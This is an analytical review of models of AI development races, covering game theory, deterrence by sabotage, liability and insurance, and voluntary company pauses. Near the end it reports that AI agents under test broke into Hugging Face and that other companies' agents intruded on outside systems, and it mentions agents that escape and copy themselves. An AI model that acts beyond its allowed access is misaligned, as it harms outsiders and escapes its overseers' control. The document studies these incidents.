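- The *winner's advantage* is 0 if a safe defeat is as good as a safe victory and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, measures how bad disaster is on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- *Technological uncertainty* is meant to represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations one state always wins, so in practice it measures how far luck can overcome the capability gap.

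A state that pauses and wins faces no risk of disaster, while one that races and wins faces a 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at expert surveys. Median forecasts of extinction in these surveys are often around 5 per cent, but many researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some comparable disaster. The 15 per cent figure is a reasonable guess, and the results depend on it.

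Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. A state that races gives up 0.15 of its safety for speed. The model divides this by the uncertainty to get 1.5 and multiplies the state's odds of winning by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5. Its chance of winning against a rival that pauses therefore rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better if *C* is at least 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing is better only if *C* is at least 8.9.

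These two thresholds separate three of the paper's four "worlds". Both states race in *Preemption* (*C* below 1.6), face a stag hunt in *Trust* (*C* between 1.6 and 8.9), and pause whatever the other does in *Safe Harmony* (*C* above 8.9). The essay's example, in which disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, has a *C* of 4 on this scale, because Roussel and colleagues measure from a safe defeat rather than the status quo. So the example is a stag hunt in both models if the risk is 15 per cent.

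The fourth world, *Subversion*, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused, and *C* is 2. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to risk disaster. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, so it races. The chance of disaster is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both had raced. A long lead makes the frontrunner careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but the laggard may still race.

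The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, Trust begins at a *C* of 2.9 for evenly matched states. If the risk stays at 15 per cent but the uncertainty doubles to 0.2, Trust begins at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at only 2.2, because a small gain in speed matters less when the outcome depends more on luck.

Roussel and colleagues present this as an argument for a moratorium, but they model something closer to a careful race. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins. A real moratorium would also require the frontrunner to give up an 88 per cent chance of a safe victory. Each state in the model chooses only once, so the model can't represent states that watch each other and respond over time.

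### A danger that people don't believe in

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people may race even when racing is bad for them. She imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses, which might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, through their own gates before their enemies can. That other cities are dragging in their horses is not a good enough reason to drag in your own. Grace thinks this matters because developers use the importance of winning to justify endangering other people and giving up on coordination.

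This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that racing must benefit the racers because they are doing it. But it is also a problem for anyone who expects self-interest to prevent a race. In the legend, it was in the Trojans' interest to leave the horse outside, but they brought it in because they didn't believe the warnings.

People act with restraint because of the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real one. Suppose the risk in Table 4 is 20 per cent, but one country's leaders think it is 5 per cent. They expect to gain from building whether or not their rival does, so they build. The rival's leaders know the true risk and would have preferred that neither country build. But once they realise that the other country will build, they do better by building too. One sceptical country is therefore enough to start a race between two. The more developers there are, the more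 likely it is that at least one is sceptical.

Shah said he would worry more about races if the risk was real but not everyone agreed that it was. By his account of Christiano's interview, Christiano thought that people cared little about AI risk because the arguments for it were not yet very compelling, and that they would take better arguments more seriously. Even a proof that nobody could make advanced AI safe would help, since nobody wants to build an AI that works against them. Someone who already found the arguments compelling would have to draw a gloomier conclusion, because most people had heard them and carried on as before.

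Warnings can also lose their effect. Hanson worried that AI safety had thousands of "fans" who would predict doom more confidently than the researchers did, and that people would learn to ignore the subject when the predictions failed. If he is right, campaigning too early to raise the perceived risk could leave people less worried when the danger is real.

### Whether fear of AI is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would move the world towards Trust or Safe Harmony. They begin with an open letter from March 2023, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden then signed an executive order requiring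 developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is good evidence that AI risk became a mainstream political subject after 2022, but much weaker evidence that the leaders who would have to stop a race have come to fear disaster more than defeat. A government gives up far less by signing a declaration or founding an institute that tests models than by surrendering a lead. The paper itself mentions that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

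The polls show that many people are worried about AI, but they don't show that worry has grown, because their questions were different. Roussel and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites another, from October 2025, in which 53 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday.

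Government concern can also fall. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* cited Biden's order as a clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserves. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Events since the preprint appeared in May 2026 support its claim about developers better than its claim about governments. Over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of the largest companies endorsed a slower pace. But the US Treasury's stated reason for not pausing was that China wouldn't. If that was its real reason, more fear of AI would not be enough to make it support a pause. It would also need some reason to expect Chinese restraint, as a state in the Trust world does. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, according to the essay, but it's unclear how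 well that predicts what China would do.

### The threat of sabotage

A government that isn't afraid of losing control may still hold back if it expects a frightened rival to sabotage its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, claimed that great powers were already in this position. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no great power would let a rival build something that could destroy it. They also think frontier AI is vulnerable to sabotage, because data centres are hard to hide underground, AI companies have lax security and chip supply chains are fragile.

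A saboteur would act before the superintelligence exists, so the threat doesn't depend on revenge, as nuclear deterrence does, and it can work even if nobody could prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to warn each other that they would act if a rival let AI systems do AI research without people involved. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

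The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a country which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, it might as well try, since it risks only the money it spends and might succeed. The threat then deters only if sabotage is almost certain to work or leads to something worse, such as war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that the threat could push it towards safer methods. That would slow the racer without deterring it.

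The threat also shows little sign of restraining anyone yet. Data centres may be vulnerable, but that won't hold a government back unless it expects an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but predict that attitudes will change as officials understand the stakes. They also don't think self-interest is enough to keep the peace. They expect rational states to escalate unless they take cooperative measures, such as discussing which projects would provoke sabotage and letting each other verify what they are building.

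Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to bomb them, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But many of the measures that protect a model from sabotage also protect it from theft, which every developer has a selfish reason to prevent.

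## When rival companies would slow down unprompted

In the games of the previous section, each side chooses once. Real companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a company slows down, its rivals may follow, and if it speeds up, it can expect them to speed up too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when these responses would keep two firms at a safe pace if both care only about profit and no government intervenes. The answer depends mainly on how the danger of racing compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down.

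### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm picks a *development speed* between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its *capability* is its starting level plus everything it has added since. A pause freezes capability without reducing it, and the firm can start again whenever it likes. The model has four other parts:

- The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm that races for long enough will always overtake it. A firm on the threshold paces by developing at speed *g*.
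- The *hazard* is the chance of disaster per unit of time. It depends only on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold and positive above it, and it may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- The *profit exponents* are α and β. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). So α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.
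- The *discount rate*, *r*, measures how impatient the firms are.

Suppose both firms are on the threshold, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β, or 1. If both pace, it grows at half that rate, so each firm gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5, in growth. If only one firm paces, its rival's capability keeps rising at full speed, and the pacing firm's profit grows at *g*α − β, or 0. That is a larger loss of (1 − *g*)α, or 1, compared with both racing.

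In return, pacing avoids the hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, it can be compared directly with these two costs. If it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh first convert it into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. It equals 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β), where *R* is the value of joint racing from the threshold divided by the firm's current rate of profit.

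**Table 5. The three regions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe***

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing at all times an equilibrium? | Can two firms on the threshold pace permanently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

These cutoffs are high. Suppose a company's profits would grow by 40 per cent a year if everyone raced and by 20 per cent if everyone paced. Assuming racing carries the same risk of disaster every year, the company would prefer joint pacing only if that risk were at least 14 per cent a year. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10 per cent or more are not yearly figures, so a company that believed them and cared only about profit could easily prefer to race.

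### A leader who slows alone

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader exactly on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival, with a capability of 0.2 against 0.1. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.3448 times its current rate of profit. If it paces until the rival catches up, then races again because the rival never slowed, its future profits are worth 0.3396 times that rate. The short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead, so the leader races.

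The same slowdown benefits the leader if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, and is then worth about 0.370 to the leader by the paper's formulas. Two firms that start level on the threshold and pace from the beginning get 0.4 each. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after drawing level. It risks little by slowing down, which is the better bet if the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow.

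A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With these numbers, a lead of more than about 0.29 takes so long to close that the leader would rather race forever than wait, even if its rival would certainly pace after catching up. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and spend part of it on safety. In this model, a leader on the threshold will pace regardless of its lead only if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. However, he has governments in mind, and they care about more than profit.

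### How the threat of a race sustains pacing

Fudenberg and Koh describe a plan that achieves pacing when pacing is possible. Two firms on the threshold both pace. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up. Because the rival responds immediately, the leader gets almost no lead to profit from. It can stay ahead only by racing for ever with its rival right behind, and above the lower cutoff, racing like this is worth less to it than pacing.

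The firms can also use a harsher plan, in which both pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing at every level of capability they would pass through. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions. The limit on the hazard makes the threat credible, because within that limit a firm facing a racing rival would race too. At higher hazards it might not, but the threat is then less necessary, because a firm would rather pace beside a pacing rival even if the rival never retaliated.

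This kind of cooperation isn't always safe. In part of the middle region, when α exceeds the sum of *r* and the hazard, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### What "pacing only" means

Fudenberg and Koh call the region above the upper cutoff "pacing only", which sounds stronger than what they prove. They compare two plans there and show that the pacing plan is an equilibrium, while racing at all times is not, because a leader on the threshold would gain by pacing briefly before resuming the race. This doesn't rule out other equilibria that are unsafe.

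These results are about *Markov perfect* equilibria, in which each firm's plan depends only on the current position and must be the best response from every position. In *subgame perfect* equilibria, plans may also depend on the history of play. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date in these equilibria, but only if *r* is greater than α and *g* is greater than one half. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because *g* is exactly one half.

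They also prove that two firms on the threshold will always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and *r* plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, the second condition fails whenever the first holds, because the fraction is 5 and *r* plus any hazard below the cutoff is less than 3.5. Permanent pacing is still impossible below the cutoff, because either firm can guarantee itself more by racing, but the theorem doesn't exclude some mixture of racing and slower periods.

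Under the pacing plan, firms still race from some starting positions. Above the threshold, existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that pause give up growth immediately but become fully safe only when the threshold catches up. If that would take too long, both firms race forever. With a constant hazard of 1.5, which is well inside the pacing-only region, and the example's other numbers unchanged, two level firms will pause only if the threshold can catch up within about 0.23 units of time, which is how long joint racing takes to raise profits by a quarter. This is worrying because people who want to give safety research time to catch up presumably think it is already behind.

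### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress lets firms grow faster while pacing, so they give up less by pacing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.4, with α and β as before. If *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and permanent pacing is impossible. If *g* is 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and both racing and pacing are possible. If *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is possible.

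When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing more attractive, because a race against a fast-moving threshold takes longer to become very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster progress still favours pacing overall, as long as the hazard doesn't rise more and more steeply. But it may not be enough to end the race. With a hazard proportional to that distance and the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1 if each unit of distance adds 4 or less to the hazard.

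Patience favours pacing because the worst dangers of a race come late, while the extra profit starts immediately. An impatient firm gives those dangers little weight. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the actual hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to distance. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 2 and nothing else changes, the effective hazard rises to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is the same at every distance, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

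### Hidden models and slow detection

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability. But AI companies have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profit, create risk or become visible to the rival. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. The rival can't develop faster than full speed, so if both then race, the cheating firm keeps that lead until a disaster occurs.

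Between the cutoffs, pacing may therefore last only if the lag is short. With the example's numbers, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If joint racing multiplied profits by 2.7 in a year, these lags would be about seven months and one month. More patient firms can tolerate longer lags. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag from 0.61 to about 1.4.

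Joint pacing fails at every lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. But with a deployment lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that is level with a determined racer would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger. This result uses *Nash* equilibrium, a weaker standard that requires only that neither firm could gain by adopting a different plan at the outset. So once firms hide their internal models, even extreme danger makes joint pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

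Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, which is roughly the access Amodei has promised. The lag that matters is the time before a rival learns about a new capability, so a company could reveal its progress promptly and still wait to release the model. The assumption that undeployed models create no risk probably makes hidden racing look more attractive than it is. If an internal model can cause a disaster, a company racing in secret faces that danger before it earns anything from the model.

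*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) had already studied slow detection in a different model. Two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only development is dangerous, so firms can safely keep using what they have built, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop too. That point isn't necessarily safe. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the cumulative chance of disaster is about 78 per cent by the time both firms stop there.

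If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider two firms that would each prefer to stop immediately if the other did, but that suspect the other will never stop, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and racing to disaster are equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping is then no longer an equilibrium until detection becomes much faster.

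### Which way the assumptions lean

Restricting the model to two firms probably makes pacing look too easy. With more firms, each has to expect restraint from all the others, and a single firm that ignores the hazard can push the frontier forward alone. On the other hand, if each additional rival cut a firm's profit as much as the first one did, joint racing would be less profitable, so firms would prefer joint pacing even at a lower hazard. But slowing down alone would cost a firm just as much as before, so moving from racing to pacing would still be hard.

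*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that firms know the hazard and where the threshold is. Real companies have to guess, and one that underestimates the danger can start a race, as a sceptical country can in the one-shot games. So this assumption also favours pacing. Uncertainty about the threshold also makes agreements harder to police, because a rival that has broken an agreement may look just like one that honestly believes safety research is further along.

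The model assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, which could bias the result either way. If companies that pace move researchers and computing power into safety work, the threshold will rise faster and pacing will be easier than the model implies. But safety researchers may need advanced AI systems to study or to help with the research, in which case slower capability progress would also slow safety. Companies might also neglect safety research because their rivals would benefit from it without paying.

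Fudenberg and Koh point out that counting only a firm's lost profits overstates how hard pacing is. If a company's leaders consider disaster ten times as bad as losing the company's future profits, a hazard of 0.1 restrains them as much as a hazard of 1.0 restrains a firm that cares only about profit. For the company that would grow by 40 or 20 per cent a year, the risk at which joint pacing becomes preferable falls from 14 per cent a year to about 1.5 per cent. This is the best reason to think that real companies might pace where the firms in the model would not. But every disaster in the model destroys both firms. A disaster that killed many people but left the industry in business would cost the companies less, so the prospect of it would restrain them less.

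Development costs nothing in the model, so it leaves out the money real companies would save by slowing down, which would give them more reason to do so. Profits in the model also rise smoothly with capability, and no firm wins a lasting prize by reaching some level first. A company that expects such a prize has more reason to break away than α and β can represent. This second omission seems more serious, given how often people in the industry talk about winning.

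### Models that reach other answers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, do include a large reward for being first. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But the model leaves some room for unprompted restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, which may take more than a press release, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

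*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about the effect of danger. In its model, rivals deploy a risky technology earlier than they should, and the gap widens as the risk of catastrophe grows. Higher risk therefore doesn't deter the race, and the paper concludes that voluntary coordination isn't enough. It proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger can also fail to slow a firm that is level with a rival who will race regardless, because the firm's own restraint wouldn't make anyone safer. Danger encourages a firm to slow down in that model only when its restraint can reduce the risk, either because it is in the lead or because its rival will slow down too.

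Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how little one laboratory can achieve when it can't count on such a response. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on capability research. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories each choose 50 per cent. Their AI then takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint value would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If one laboratory alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share only to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. Slowing down alone therefore achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would.

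The outcome in this scenario depends heavily on the number of laboratories. Two laboratories would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95 per cent, the maximum possible, and face an 81 per cent chance.

Gan also finds that better safety research makes laboratories race harder. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept to their old speed. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

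These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and the laboratories in Gan's model each choose their research share only once, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. The model is therefore weak evidence against pacing that depends on such a threat, but it is better evidence about the lack of a finish line. In the main scenario, the contest for a commercial prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating the share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that share falls to 44 per cent.

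In Gan's model, laboratories would slow down without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk added by its own research, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. This requires far more openness than letting an evaluator report on progress. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever the laboratories published.

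## Whether markets, law and company policy restrain developers

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company holds back only because a disaster would end its profits. Real companies can also lose customers and employees, and they may have to pay damages or higher insurance premiums. Regulators may step in after an accident. Flying became safe under similar pressures, even though airlines kept competing. If AI is similar, ordinary institutions may solve some of its coordination problems by default.

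### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, and added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and take particular care where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main reason people stay in charge, because an AI system that nobody can control properly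 will make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

They don't expect markets alone to restrain developers. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and their examples include American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and customers couldn't easily tell which companies were careful. The races ended once regulation made the companies pay for poor safety. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators required circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. These examples support the optimists, because the default includes governments acting when an accident has frightened people, but in each case the regulation came only after the accidents had happened.

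Narayanan and Kapoor's main recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, deployed its cars cautiously, has the best safety results and leads the industry. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures. Regulators needed few detailed rules, because every company knew it could lose its licence.

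Four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, fits the explanation less well. It has also been aggressive, and it is still in the business despite facing lawsuits and regulators. The explanation is convincing for Cruise, since a robotaxi company can't do much without a licence. But it depends on crashes happening in public, on everyone being able to see whose car it was, and on the damage being small enough that the company survives to be punished. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on these algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

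Narayanan and Kapoor also see no obvious reason for governments to race by neglecting safety, because most accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which a public backlash held back in many countries. This doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's worry about who develops AI first, because Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing how countries use AI, and they leave out military AI.

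The journalist Derek Thompson summarises the historical pattern as early safety chaos, after which regulation eventually catches up. Catching up can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that societies have had over a century to develop safety standards for transport, and that in the car's early decades, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Governments may have time to learn in the same way if AI spreads slowly, but they may not if AI can do great harm before it has spread.

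### Harm from models that nobody has bought

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability, according to Platformer. Anthropic's and Meta's agents have also intruded on other organisations' systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

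The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before the market has had any chance to judge it. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable product, but they had no say over agents that OpenAI was still testing. This poses a problem for the normal-technology view, which holds that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they class this as misalignment, meaning that a system acts against its developer's intentions, and think catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss. One break-in doesn't prove them wrong about catastrophes. They could also point out that OpenAI treated the attack as an engineering fault and set about fixing it, much as they would predict.

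Slow adoption hasn't slowed development much either. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece from late 2026, observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that only a few can make full use of the newest models. Developers keep training more capable ones, partly because many of them expect the winner of the race to gain a permanent lead. That belief is enough to keep a company racing, whatever its customers want. Companies are also under pressure to show revenue soon because of what they have already spent on training.

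### What customers, courts and regulators can't see

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield studied these incentives while at OpenAI, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start from an ideal market, in which everyone knows how dangerous each product is, customers prefer safer products, and companies bear the cost of the harm they do. Companies in such a market will spend the right amount on safety. The AI market falls short of this ideal in several ways.

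Customers can't inspect an AI system themselves, just as airline passengers can't check an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which systems fail doesn't help if the failure is irreversible. The developer may not know how dangerous its system is either, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it expects to pay for every accident. A regulator without good information may be too strict or too lenient.

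The Hugging Face attack illustrates the shortage of information. Platformer notes that American law did not require OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the attack. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate for six days, and they published a 91-page report. Customers, insurers and courts need this kind of information before they can put pressure on anyone, but a company that expected a worse report could have kept the researchers out.

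Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test, and Askell and colleagues think much of the harm from AI will fall on outsiders like it. They compare this to a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as drivers. Liability law can deal with such a case because an injured pedestrian can sue. It is less useful when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people, as with a general loss of trust in what they read online, or when it falls on people not yet born, who can't sue.

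Askell and her colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. The same could happen with AI, but they doubt it would happen fast enough if progress were very rapid. A company that could gain a huge advantage from one advance would have little reason to care about market feedback that arrived afterwards.

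However, they also think that treating companies as pure profit-seekers is too pessimistic, and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. Staff have some influence. When over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called their petition "very important", according to a reporter quoted in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them. Threatening to resign gives them influence, but those who leave over safety no longer have a say in what the company builds next.

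### A catastrophe larger than the company

Even a perfectly informed company has too little reason to prevent a disaster if the damages would be more than it could pay. Askell and her colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it is one of the most serious weaknesses in the case for liability.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, including its expected future profits, and can lose no more than that. Its next project has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident. It could halve that chance for $3 billion, for example by paying for better security or by waiting a few months and losing profit to rivals. Table 6 shows the value of this precaution for accidents of three sizes, calculated as 0.5 per cent of the loss each accident would cause.

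**Table 6. What halving a 1 per cent risk is worth**

| Damage from the accident | Value to society as a whole | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $20 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the company could pay for all of it, so its interests match everyone else's. The precaution would be worth less than its $3 billion cost, and the company is right to skip it. At $1 trillion, the precaution is worth more than it costs, but the company still skips it because 90 per cent of the damage would fall on other people. At $20 trillion, the precaution is worth far more to society than it costs, but it is worth no more to the company than it was at $1 trillion.

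The company would need at least $600 billion of its own at stake to buy the precaution. Google's parent company is worth several times that, so it would buy this one. But a $3 trillion company facing a $20 trillion accident would spend at most $15 billion on a precaution worth $100 billion. An accident that killed everyone would leave no courts to award damages. Directors may still hold back because they fear for their own lives, as earlier sections discussed, but liability wouldn't be the reason.

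Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since it might "take down civilization with it". They see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that powerful. Limiting companies' power would help if only a very large company could do so much damage, as in their example of one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. But it could make things worse if a small company's escaped agent could do as much, because a small company has less to lose and so less reason to pay for precautions. In Table 6, a company worth $10 billion would pay only $50 million for the precaution that is worth $5 billion or $100 billion to everyone.

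Compulsory insurance could put more money at stake. Suppose the law required the $100 billion company to carry a further $400 billion of cover. For the $1 trillion accident, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $2 billion, which the insurer could pass on as a lower premium. With the $0.5 billion the company saves directly, the total saving would be $2.5 billion, still slightly less than the precaution costs. The cover would have to exceed $500 billion. Askell and her colleagues warn that some losses may be too large for any insurer to meet. Insurers also base premiums on past accidents, and AI has not yet caused one on this scale.

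Rules that apply before an accident avoid the problem. If a regulator can block a model's release until the company takes the $3 billion precaution, a company that expects to earn $5 billion from the model will pay for the precaution, regardless of the size of the possible disaster. This is why Askell and her colleagues favour industry self-regulation or international oversight over liability if AI advances in sudden jumps.

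### The companies' own pauses

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, though no law required it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

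OpenAI wrote that this restraint brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitored. The second reason is also some evidence that company policy restrains developers, because OpenAI acted on a warning about a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the attack.

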